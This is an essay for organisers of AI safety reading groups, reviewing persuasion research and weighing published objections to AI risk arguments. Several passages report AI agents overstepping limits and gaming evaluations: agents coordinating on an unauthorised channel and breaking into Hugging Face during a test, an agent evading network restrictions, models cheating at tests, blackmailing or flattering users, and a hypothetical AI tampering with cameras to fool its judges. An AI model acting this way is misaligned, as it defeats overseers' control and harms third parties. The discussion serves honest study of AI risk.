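Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley concluded from the two experiments that a two-sided message is better unless the audience already agrees and will never hear the other side. Hardly any AI safety group has an audience like that, since its members can find critics online or in the computer science department. So even an organiser who cares only about recruitment has a reason to include objections.

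The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The conclusion was again false, and this time the two-sided programme was better at keeping people convinced of it.

Cohen also reports a 1955 study by Donald Thistlethwaite and Joseph Kamenetzky that complicates the rule. They found that including facts that supported the other side made a message less persuasive if listeners didn't already know them, but so did leaving out well-known facts. An organiser trying to maximise conviction would therefore mention only well-known objections, and participants would miss the unfamiliar ones, which they would learn the most from.

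### How large the differences are

The result of a single experiment may depend on its topic or script, so researchers use meta-analyses to average the results of many experiments. Results on two-sided messages looked inconsistent for a long time, partly because researchers grouped messages that refute the objections with messages that leave them unanswered.

Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, compared one-sided messages with messages that refuted objections and messages that raised objections but left them unanswered. They used 17 different messages so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. Messages that refuted objections persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages and then messages that left objections unanswered. An earlier meta-analysis and Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same order.

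Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, summarised in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), found that refuting objections was more persuasive than ignoring them, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Mentioning objections without refuting them was less persuasive than ignoring them, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.

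These effects are small. If half of all listeners are persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54 in 100 are persuaded when they hear the objections refuted, compared with about 46 in 100 when they hear no objections. A correlation of −0.05 means that about 47 or 48 in 100 are persuaded when the objections go unanswered, compared with 52 or 53 when nobody mentions them. In a discussion group of eight, either difference is less than one person. Organisers who fear that unanswered objections weaken conviction are right on average, but the effect is hardly large enough to justify redesigning a course.

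Results also varied widely around the average. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed all 107 comparisons, with 20,111 participants, without separating the two kinds of two-sided message. The mean correlation was −0.002, which is roughly what one would expect if refuting objections made messages slightly more persuasive, leaving them unanswered made messages slightly less persuasive, and the two effects cancelled out. The prediction interval, the range where the result of another similar study would probably fall, was −0.28 to 0.27. In the terms used above, the next two-sided message could persuade 36 people in 100 where a one-sided message persuades 64, or the other way round.

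Knowing more about the audience doesn't make the effect much easier to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, and calculated 93 averages for particular kinds of message or audience. In 90 of the 93, the prediction interval included both positive and negative results. The pattern among the soldiers, where education and prior opinion seemed to decide the result, is therefore not a reliable guide for an organiser. Nobody can predict from these studies whether objections will raise or lower conviction in a particular group.

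Other choices had larger effects. Giving more evidence had an average advantage of 0.225 across 31 studies, the second largest of the 30 choices. It was one of only two whose prediction interval lay entirely above zero; the other was a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener. Spelling out an argument's steps had an average advantage of about 0.14. If a week on objections weakens conviction, this may be because it replaces a week of evidence for the case. An organiser worried about this could make room for objections by cutting the weakest supporting text.

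*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that strong arguments gain a bigger advantage over weak ones when people think harder about a message, usually because the topic affects them personally. This should reassure organisers who think their arguments are good, since two hours of reading and discussion should produce more thought than a radio programme does. It is the closest the research comes to the asymmetric weapon Scott Alexander wanted, one that works better for the side that is right. But researchers often choose their "strong" arguments by asking a test audience which ones it finds convincing, and a convincing argument can have a false conclusion.

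### How inoculation works

Lumsdaine and Janis had shown that hearing objections early can protect a belief later. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire tried to explain why by comparing it to vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, which prompts it to build defences without making it ill. McGuire thought that a weakened objection could similarly prompt people to build defences for a belief without persuading them to give it up.

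McGuire started with beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People hold these confidently but have no practice in defending them, much as someone raised in a germ-free room has no immunity. In an experiment he and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961, students read either arguments supporting such a belief or objections to it with refutations. Two days later they read a strong attack on the belief.

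Students' agreement with a belief averaged about 12.6 on a 15-point scale when they had read neither a defence of it nor an attack on it. Agreement fell to about 6.6 among those who read only the attack. Reading supporting arguments before the attack hardly helped, with agreement averaging about 7.4. Among students who first read objections along with refutations of them, agreement after the attack averaged about 10.3.

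The process has two parts. In the first, called threat, an objection shows people that their belief is vulnerable, which gives them a reason to strengthen it. In the second, called refutational pre-emption, a refutation gives them a reply and an example of how to produce one. McGuire (1961) expected supporting arguments to become useful too once they were combined with refuted objections. He reasoned that people ignore arguments for something that seems obvious, but pay attention after the shock of seeing it challenged. An objection that is too strong, however, may overturn the belief it was supposed to protect.

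Refuting one objection also protects against others. Papageorgis and McGuire found that students who had read refutations of some objections were better at resisting an attack that used entirely different ones. Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, reviewed 54 tests and found no significant difference in protection between objections that people had seen refuted and objections that were new to them. Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people with no preparation by 0.43 of a standard deviation, which means the average inoculated person held on to the belief more firmly than about two-thirds of the unprepared people.

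Since then, researchers have mostly used inoculation against misinformation, for example with online games that teach players how fake news manipulates people. They disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of two such games and concluded that players had become more inclined to call any news item false, including true ones. But Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled more than thirty inoculation experiments and found that people got better at telling reliable news from unreliable news. The disagreement matters for reading groups because organisers should want participants to reject bad criticisms while remaining open to good ones.

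Inoculation research doesn't apply neatly to newcomers, because not all of them believe the case for concern before the first session. The theory fits them better once the early weeks have convinced them, and it may fit their earlier scepticism better still. The Finnish university's online course quickly dismissed the paper-clip machine, so its students met a weak version of the case for concern together with a refutation. Inoculation theory predicts that they would then resist stronger versions.

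### Protecting conviction and informing people

An organiser who wanted to protect participants' conviction above all else could apply this research by choosing only two or three weak objections, such as that a machine can always be unplugged or that only science fiction fans worry about AI, and giving facilitators a polished reply to each. The syllabus would look balanced, and participants would feel that they had heard the critics. They would probably then be harder to persuade when they met a critic with stronger arguments.

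But they would know little more about the real dispute. A participant might later meet a machine-learning researcher who argues that training on human feedback already gives AI systems roughly the goals people intend. If the course never mentioned this argument, and the participant resists it because of the earlier refutations, the course has made them confident about something it didn't teach them.

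Someone who has watched several objections fail has some reason to expect the next one to fail too, and has practised looking for the flaw. This makes the protection reasonable if the organiser picked the objections at random or picked the best ones, but not if the organiser picked them because they were easy to answer. The two early experiments show that the method can also work for false conclusions. In the first, the two-sided programme won over more of the men who doubted a false conclusion, though it did no better overall. In the second, it helped listeners keep believing a false conclusion after they had heard a reply.

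A course meant to support informed choice would instead include the strongest objections, especially unfamiliar ones, and give the best available reply to each. Where the reply is weak, the facilitator would say so. This will sometimes leave a strong objection unrefuted, which on average makes the course slightly less persuasive. It also breaks McGuire's rule about the dose, because someone trying to inoculate people avoids objections that have a real chance of changing their minds.

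Organisers therefore have to choose between the design that best protects conviction and the one that best informs people. Choosing to inform seems to weaken conviction only slightly on average. A correlation of −0.05 is equivalent to a difference of less than half a person in a group of eight, and it applies only to objections that the course leaves unanswered. Including an objection that organisers can honestly answer doesn't weaken conviction on average. A devastating objection could have a larger effect, but if one exists, participants have more reason than anyone to hear it before they change career.

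### False balance

Experiments bear out the worry about false balance, at least on questions where nearly all the experts agree.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of several news articles. One article gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, although the evidence overwhelmingly shows no link. Others gave only one side or covered an unrelated subject. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. Readers apparently inferred this division from the article's format, and the false impression seemed to explain much of their uncertainty.

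Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that reading conflicting comments from experts can distort people's impression of expert agreement even when they have been told how many experts are on each side. Everyone in his experiments saw a complete count of how a panel of experts had divided on an issue, and some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts, and they distinguished less clearly between issues where nearly all the experts agreed and issues where they didn't.

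Assigning one essay for a claim and one against it is therefore likely to leave participants thinking that experts are fairly evenly divided, even after they hear survey figures. That is a good reason not to pair essays on points that are more or less settled. It is a much weaker reason on questions that are open by Hand's criterion, because if experts really are divided, participants are right to think so.

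A reading list can also mislead in the other direction. If readers infer expert opinion from format, eight weeks of texts by worried researchers may suggest to them that nearly everyone who has studied the question is worried. Neither experiment tested one-sided reading on a question where experts disagree, but readers who take cues from a balanced format probably take them from an unbalanced one too.

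### Asking people to consider the opposite

Besides adding critics to the reading list, another way to get people to take the other side seriously is to ask them to. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this in *Considering the Opposite*. They recruited people with strong views on the death penalty and gave them descriptions of studies of whether it deters murder, some supporting their view and some opposing it. People normally find fault with studies that contradict their views and come away more convinced than before. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, as a judge would. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the study the same rating if it had produced the opposite result.

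Asking people to imagine the opposite result corrected much more of the bias than asking them to be fair, which did little. A second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, found the same thing. Presumably people told to be fair believe they already are, whereas the more specific instruction gives them something to do.

This technique adds no reading time and is easy to adapt. A participant who takes a graph of rapid progress in AI as strong evidence that very capable systems are coming can ask whether they would trust an equally good graph that showed progress slowing down. Sceptics can ask themselves the same question in reverse. But the technique only helps people judge the evidence they have and won't supply objections they have never heard, so it can supplement critics' texts but not replace them. It may also do less for newcomers without strong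 opinions, since Lord, Lepper and Preston studied people who had them.

### From a fifteen-minute programme to an eight-week course

Most of this research used a single short message and measured attitudes soon afterwards. A typical reading group meets for sixteen hours over two months, and organisers care about what participants do years later. Small effects might add up over that time or fade within days, and these experiments can't show which. They also concern soldiers, vaccines, consumer products and the death penalty. The few studies of arguments about AI risk are better evidence of what a course does.

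Being persuaded can also have larger consequences in a reading group. A soldier gave up nothing by raising his estimate of the war's length by six months, but a student who accepts the case for concern may leave a degree or turn down a job, and will probably examine the argument more carefully before acting on it. If so, the quality of the arguments should matter more in a reading group than it did in the experiments, and whether the texts are one-sided or two-sided may matter less.

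The soldiers also couldn't leave. Researchers usually compare only people who heard an entire message, so they don't learn who would have walked out. Reading groups can easily lose half their members during a term. If leaving out objections made the remaining participants slightly more convinced but drove away two sceptical machine-learning students in week three, the one-sided course would look better in an experiment that measured only those who stayed.

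Members of a reading group also talk to each other, whereas most of these experiments treated listeners as separate individuals. The psychologist Leon Festinger raised this problem in 1955. As Cohen explains, the two-sided programme about Soviet bombs may have set off arguments among its listeners in the week before they heard the reply. If so, those arguments may have caused some of the effect that Lumsdaine and Janis attributed to the programme. Reading groups have such conversations every week, and a participant who spends an hour arguing about an objection with seven other people may well remember the discussion better than the text.

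## Choosing which objections to assign

An organiser with two hours for objections has room for three or four short texts. The most famous critics are the easiest to find, but fame is a poor guide to whether an argument is good or still fits the facts. A more careful choice takes five steps:

1. Write down each premise of the case for concern, and the conclusion.
2. For each one, find the strongest objection that informed people still defend.
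3. Prefer a text by someone who believes the objection.
4. Check what the text claims about AI against events up to the start of term.
5. Find the best reply, and write down what would still divide the two sides after each had read the other.

The first step matters because an organiser can easily pick four good essays that all attack premise 2, the claim that an AI may have goals nobody intended. For the second step, it helps to ask a few people who accept the case which objection would most lower their estimate of the danger if it were right. Their answer may well differ from the objection they most enjoy discussing.

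John Stuart Mill gave the reason for the third step in 1859, when he wrote in *On Liberty* that people need to hear arguments from those who actually believe them. Someone who accepts the case for concern tends to write up the version of an objection that they know how to answer. This step is only a preference, though, because some of the best-organised criticism comes from people who are worried about AI. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument, some of which she thinks can probably be filled. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

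### Whether good critiques exist

Some people doubt that the second step will turn up much, and they argued about this in the comments on a course Eleni Angelou had posted online. One commenter expected to side with her against the critics at least 80% of the time but noticed that nearly all the required reading came from the rationalist and effective altruist communities. This person wrote that students should be able to tell an uncontroversial fact from a view that other teachers at the same university would find crazy. Another commenter suggested adding articles and tweets by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who dismisses the danger.

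Others replied that such criticisms were too weak to deserve the space, and one felt that having students pick apart bad opinions would be like gloating. A commenter also quoted the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who had looked for a sceptical work as deep as the best writing in favour of concern but hadn't found one, and could recommend only three short pieces. The commenter pointed out that people in AI safety had written two of them while playing devil's advocate, and that LeCun had co-written the third.

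Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, had noticed the same shortage a few years earlier. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, report that very few sceptical experts had written out point by point where they disagreed. Garfinkel trusted the arguments less as a result, because millions of dollars and many career changes depended on them and hardly anyone had tried to find their flaws. He still thought that AI was among the best things to work on. An organiser who finds no strong critique of a premise should consider that few people may have tried to write one, as well as that the premise may be sound.

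The shortage is less severe now, because several people who reject the case have published long essays since 2023. None of them answers it premise by premise at book length, so organisers still can't rely on a single text. But a combination of essays can cover all four premises, so the people who say that course designers should look further afield are right.

The commenters also wanted different things from a critic. LeCun is influential and participants will eventually hear his views, so there is reason to tell them what he thinks. But his influence doesn't justify spending half an hour on his tweets if someone else has made a better argument for the same conclusion. A facilitator can mention the famous critics briefly and assign readings from the critics with the strongest arguments.

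### What sceptics close to the subject doubted

Published essays may not contain the doubts that participants have. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement who either denied that general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, or thought that the movement overrated AI safety. He recruited them from the movement's online groups by inviting people who found the concern overblown.

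These people knew the case for AI safety. Half had spent between 10 and 50 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and another 40% had spent at least 100. AI or machine learning was at least a small part of the job for 45% of them.

Many of their doubts were about whether very capable AI would arrive soon. A translator had heard for decades that machines were about to take over the profession, and still spent working days correcting the machines' mistakes. Another interviewee argued that existing systems only capture statistical relationships, and that general intelligence also needs something else that nobody has identified. On this view, progress on the statistical part doesn't show that general intelligence is getting closer.

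Other interviewees doubted that a very capable AI could do much harm. One said that people have become no more intelligent in the last ten thousand years, but became powerful by organising in large groups, which a lone machine can't do. Others said that an AI would need money, hardware and human helpers, and that somebody would notice. In several comments, interviewees assumed that a person would always check a machine's solution before anyone carried it out.

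Trötzmüller didn't count how often each argument came up, so the interviews can't show which doubts are most common. They are still a useful warning against assigning only the best-known exchanges among alignment researchers, which concentrate on premise 2. A group that reads only those could spend its two hours on whether training gives advanced AI good goals while half its members are wondering whether such AI will ever exist.

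Casual conversations with other members of the movement had prompted Trötzmüller to do the interviews. He writes that some of the sceptics he met had well-reasoned arguments, but others relied on points already convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across, and had stopped thinking about the question. That is a good reason for the fifth step, finding the best reply. Trötzmüller started out believing that the risk was substantial and didn't change his mind, so another listener might have judged the arguments differently.

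### How objections go out of date

One of the 22 interviewees argued that an AI could never learn to deceive people, because AI systems learn through millions of attempts and nobody could build a virtual training ground full of realistic simulated humans. Four years later, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone isn't the same as deceiving them, but the finding shows that the interviewee's reason was wrong, since it applied equally to both.

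*Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, is a more interesting case because only part of it has aged. They argued that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate. In their view, humans want power because evolution gave them a survival instinct, but AI never had to compete to survive, so it will have no such drive unless somebody builds one in. They concluded that people needn't fear AI turning on them.

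An incident in July 2026 is a good test of this. During an OpenAI evaluation of its AI agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

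The incident shows no apparent lust for power, so it doesn't refute Zador and LeCun's claim about drives. But their reassurance doesn't follow from that claim. Software with no survival instinct attacked a real company because doing so seemed useful for a narrow task. This is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts, though it is far from an attempt to take over the world.

A group can still read the essay as history. It states an intuition that many newcomers share, and they can test that intuition against the July attack. But the essay no longer fairly represents the sceptics, and a course that used it to represent them would make them look worse than they are.

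Texts that argue for concern about AI also become dated. One standard argument is that human values are so fragile that leaving out a single component would ruin the future. Grace traces this argument to a 2009 post and suspects that the plan then was closer to having people write human values down by hand. A person listing values from memory might forget to include boredom, but systems that learn from large amounts of data make different mistakes.

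### Slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* is probably the best current text against premise 1, the claim that very capable AI is coming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, but they argue that it will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control.

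The argument separates inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use the product. A method can improve overnight, but there are limits to how fast the later stages can go. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken over two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a real road can kill someone. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

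Organisations also adapt slowly. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The title "AI as Normal Technology" has caused confusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives leave many of their big decisions to AI. One puzzled reader replied that a machine able to run Apple would be far from normal. Facilitators should explain the intended meaning before the discussion starts, or the group will spend its time on the word.

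Narayanan also said he would revise his view considerably if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Participants can try the current assistants and decide whether that has happened.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The essay predicts this kind of gap. The Hugging Face attack fits the essay less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI, but these agents broke into another company during a test.

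The main reply is that slow adoption by some customers doesn't delay everyone else. The companies that build AI can use it for their own research long before hospitals adopt it, and a system that acts by itself doesn't have to wait for anyone to reorganise a factory. People still disagree about how much an AI would have to learn by slow trial and error in the outside world before it became dangerous. If it would have to learn a lot that way, society will see the danger coming.

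### Whether the goals would be bad

Premise 2 has attracted the most criticism from people who know the field well. Grace first questions whether advanced AI will pursue goals in the relentless way that makes them dangerous. She imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a better one also controls the windows, and the most extreme upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Useful systems might stop well short of that, and buyers have a reason to want them to, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

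Her critics reply that it depends on how hard the task is. A car can drive itself across town without any strange plans. But an AI asked to do something humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease, will have to find a plan that nobody has thought of, and many such plans involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. The two sides disagree about whether companies can get the hardest tasks done without systems that search so freely for plans.

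Grace also questions whether slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. People's values differ, and people don't generally consider that a catastrophe. Image generators have learned what human faces look like well enough that they almost never omit a basic feature such as the nose. If an AI learned human values equally well, it might act on them better than people do. Garfinkel made a similar point in 2020, noting that machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters although nobody could write down exactly how to do it.

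The reply is that training rewards whatever looks good to the people judging it, which can cause failures that more examples won't fix. For example, an AI that guards a building could learn to tamper with the cameras so that its owners see an undisturbed room, and the judges would give it full marks. Copying faces is also easier than surpassing people, since there are millions of faces to copy but no examples of superhuman work. And when a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result isn't a face.

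Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a more confident version of the optimists' case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic researcher who replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope argue that developers have powers over an AI that no parent or government has over a person. Developers can inspect and change all its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and they control everything it sees in training. The two argue that anyone who could do that to a human brain could calculate the changes that would produce the behaviour they wanted.

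Nate Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. He agreed that access to the weights was a reason for hope, but thought research into what they mean was too slow. Byrnes doubted that controlling what an AI sees would be enough. A person can lie in bed, stare into space and work out something new about string theory, and Byrnes expects future AI to learn that way too. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose found this comparison confusing, since nobody has shown that we should expect the brain's reward system to erase secret desires.

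The most useful reply for a reading group is in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. The commenter saw reasonable hopes of using controllable AI to help control its stronger successors, but Belrose and Pope hadn't explained how this would work. Without a concrete proposal, the commenter didn't think an estimate below 1% was justified. So a participant can accept everything Belrose and Pope say about present systems and still disagree about the estimate.

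*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a different attack on premise 2. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and their essay opens by acknowledging that critics think what they are doing will destroy the world. Their company gives them an obvious interest in the answer, but it also means they meet Mill's standard that objections should come from people who believe them.

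They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which claims that today's training methods produce minds with alien preferences. As evidence, the book's online appendix lists cases such as a model that used blackmail, models that cheated at coding or flattered their users, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all recognisably human. They also think the theory can't be tested, because its defenders treat friendly behaviour as compatible with hidden hostility, and by that logic a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

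Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts the whole network directly, so it is more like upbringing. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

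Commenters on a copy of the essay made several good replies. One pointed out that developers do adjust every weight, but with a simple rule and a rough target that would easily fit into a genome, so their control is less fine than it sounds. Another argued that "alien" was a distraction, because a single human with overwhelming power and ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. A third defended reasoning ahead of the evidence, arguing that if a person can already describe how an AI might deceive its trainers, a more capable AI could think of it too.

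The two sides' underlying disagreement is about what would count as evidence of an AI's motives. A facilitator could ask each side what it expects to see in the next two years that the other doesn't. Participants should also read some of the book, since otherwise they will know it only from people who call it theology. One commenter who was fairly convinced by the overall case thought the book presented it weakly, but the book is the version that the case's two best-known defenders chose to publish.

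### Whether intelligence is enough to take power

Grace is also the best place to start on premise 3, that an AI with unintended goals could escape human control. She questions the common claim that humans rule the planet because they are the most intelligent species, and compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from what millions of people have discovered and shared, and very little from his own brain.

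Grace argues that an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human would be a valuable researcher but wouldn't out-invent a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The AI's earnings would probably go to its owners, and it might have no legal rights and few friends. Grace also doubts that taking over the world would be worth the trouble for most goals. For example, she would like some good romance, and world domination might help a little, but it would take far too much effort.

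She then repeats the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, those goals don't match humanity's, and corporations can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world, so the argument must be missing something.

Defenders of the case answer that corporations consist of people, who coordinate badly and can't be made much more intelligent, while AI has no such limit and developers won't stop at systems slightly better than a human. One of Grace's sympathisers replied that weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful over the centuries, yet no soldier can conquer the world alone, because everyone else has better weapons too. Coups often fail because the plotters can't trust each other. If AI systems are equally bad at conspiring, people can use some of them to keep the others in check.

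In the July attack, hundreds of agents cooperated through a channel that nobody had approved, which weakens any case for safety that relies on AI systems being unable to work together. But the agents had a narrow aim, and people found out within days. Even if every AI conspiracy failed, people might not be safe, because they might legally own the whole economy but find it harder each year to get what they wanted from it.

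Barnett and colleagues add an objection about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle stage when, somewhat like Microsoft, it will be hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world. They argue that developers will notice and fix problems during that stage, as they did between the early GPT models and GPT-5.

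Events in 2026 partly fit this, since serious problems did appear early and OpenAI responded to them. But Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reports that an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a lasting fix, and the dispute is about whether fixes will keep up with the problems.

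An organiser could pair Grace's essay with a reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace’s Counterarguments*, which goes through her claims in the same order. Its author thinks all of them are likely but says that changing their mind about any one would change their overall view of the risk.

### Objections to the conclusion

Someone can accept the first three premises and still doubt that people should work on the problem. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this kind of objection most carefully. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series of blog posts, he argues that effective altruists' estimates of existential risk are often much higher than the evidence supports. Multiplying one guess by another, as in the example that gave one in eight, makes the result look better supported than the guesses are. The usual reply is that a bad argument for a high number isn't an argument for a low one. How much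 a reader should lower their estimate depends on how likely the danger seemed before anyone argued for it.

His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) argues, more surprisingly, that high estimates of risk help the case less than people think. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth 1 unit and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4 units, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If *r* is only 2%, the future is worth 49 units, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a unit in both cases. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now, but it also makes humanity less likely to last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out.

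A person who thinks the world is extremely dangerous can't appeal to the billions of years that survival would make possible unless they also believe that the danger will fall sharply after this century. Many people in AI safety believe it will, for example because a well-designed AI could help prevent later disasters. Thorstad doubts it will. The objection has no force against someone who just doesn't want the people alive today to die, since half a century's worth of human life is still an enormous amount to save.

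The most common complaint from outside the field is that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a blog post that draws on a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, argues that budgets and attention are limited, so risks that aren't the priority get overlooked. The complaint doesn't contradict any of the four premises, since AI could be extremely dangerous and additional money could still be better spent on present harms.

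It does depend on the factual claim that worry about one kind of harm crowds out worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In their survey experiments, people who read about existential risk became more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. This answers the complaint as far as public opinion goes, but it is little evidence about researchers and funders, who have to divide limited time and money. An organiser who assigns this objection should look for a reading by someone who works on present harms, because the blog post gives the objection only a few lines.

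### A table to adapt

Few groups can use all of these. For a group with room for three, good choices would be *AI as Normal Technology*, either of the optimists' essays on premise 2, and the part of Grace's essay about power. A group whose participants come from effective altruism might replace one of these with Thorstad, whose objection is aimed at people who already care about the distant future.

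AI Impacts, the research group that Grace helped to found, similarly lists arguments with selected counterarguments under each. One argument is that AI could give some people the power to impose a future that everyone else would hate, and the counterargument is that this applies to anything that empowers people. The table below instead lists objections with replies, and its last column lists what an organiser should check before each term.

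| Target | Objection | Main reply | Still in dispute | Check each term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: very capable AI is coming | Narayanan and Kapoor: products and institutions change over decades, even if methods improve quickly | AI companies adopt AI first, and a system that acts alone needn't wait for customers | How much AI must learn by slow trial and error in the world | Do general-purpose assistants work out of the box? |
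| Premise 2: its goals may be unintended | Grace: useful AI needn't pursue goals relentlessly, and nearly right values may be good enough | Hard tasks require strange plans, and training rewards what looks good | Whether the remaining errors are small or hidden | Have AI systems gamed their tests or misled their overseers? |
| Premise 2 | Belrose and Pope: developers can inspect and change everything in an AI | Having the weights isn't understanding them | Whether control of today's AI carries over to stronger AI | How much can researchers explain of what happens inside a model? |
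| Premises 2 and 3 | Barnett and colleagues: the theory of alien motives has no evidence behind it, and developers can fix problems as they appear | Sound reasoning can precede evidence, and ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous enough | What would count as evidence of motives | Did the last round of fixes hold? |
| Premise 3: it could escape control | Grace: power comes from society more than from individual intelligence | Developers will build many systems, far beyond human level | Whether AI systems would cooperate against people | Have agents coordinated without permission? |
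| Premise 4 and the conclusion | Thorstad: estimates are inflated, and lowering one century's risk gains little if later centuries are as dangerous | The danger may fall sharply after this century, and people alive now matter too | Whether the danger is temporary | Has Thorstad or a critic published a newer exchange? |
| The conclusion | *Is AI an Existential Risk?*: catastrophic risk draws attention away from other harms | Public concern about one doesn't seem to reduce concern about the other | Whether funders and researchers trade one off against the other | Where have money and laws gone recently? |

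## Placing the objections in the syllabus

An organiser who has chosen three objections still has to decide when participants will read them. Groups lose members every week, so the timing affects how many people see the objections. It also affects how well they understand them, since an argument that AI won't seek power means little to someone who hasn't heard why it might.

### A week near the end

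Part 7 of the Effective Altruism Handbook, an online introduction to the movement, is titled "What Might We Be Missing?". It comes after the part on emerging technologies and before the eighth and last part, on putting the ideas into practice. The essential readings cover the most common criticisms from outsiders, an early attempt by insiders to find the movement's weaknesses, a heated academic debate, and a thought experiment about very unlikely events with enormous consequences. The further readings include some replies, such as an argument that nearly all critics attack ideas associated with effective altruism rather than its core idea.

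The editors warn that some of the critiques are old and may no longer apply, and they invite readers to point out any important ones they have missed. A reading group could easily do both, but it would need different readings, because these criticise effective altruism rather than the case for concern about AI.

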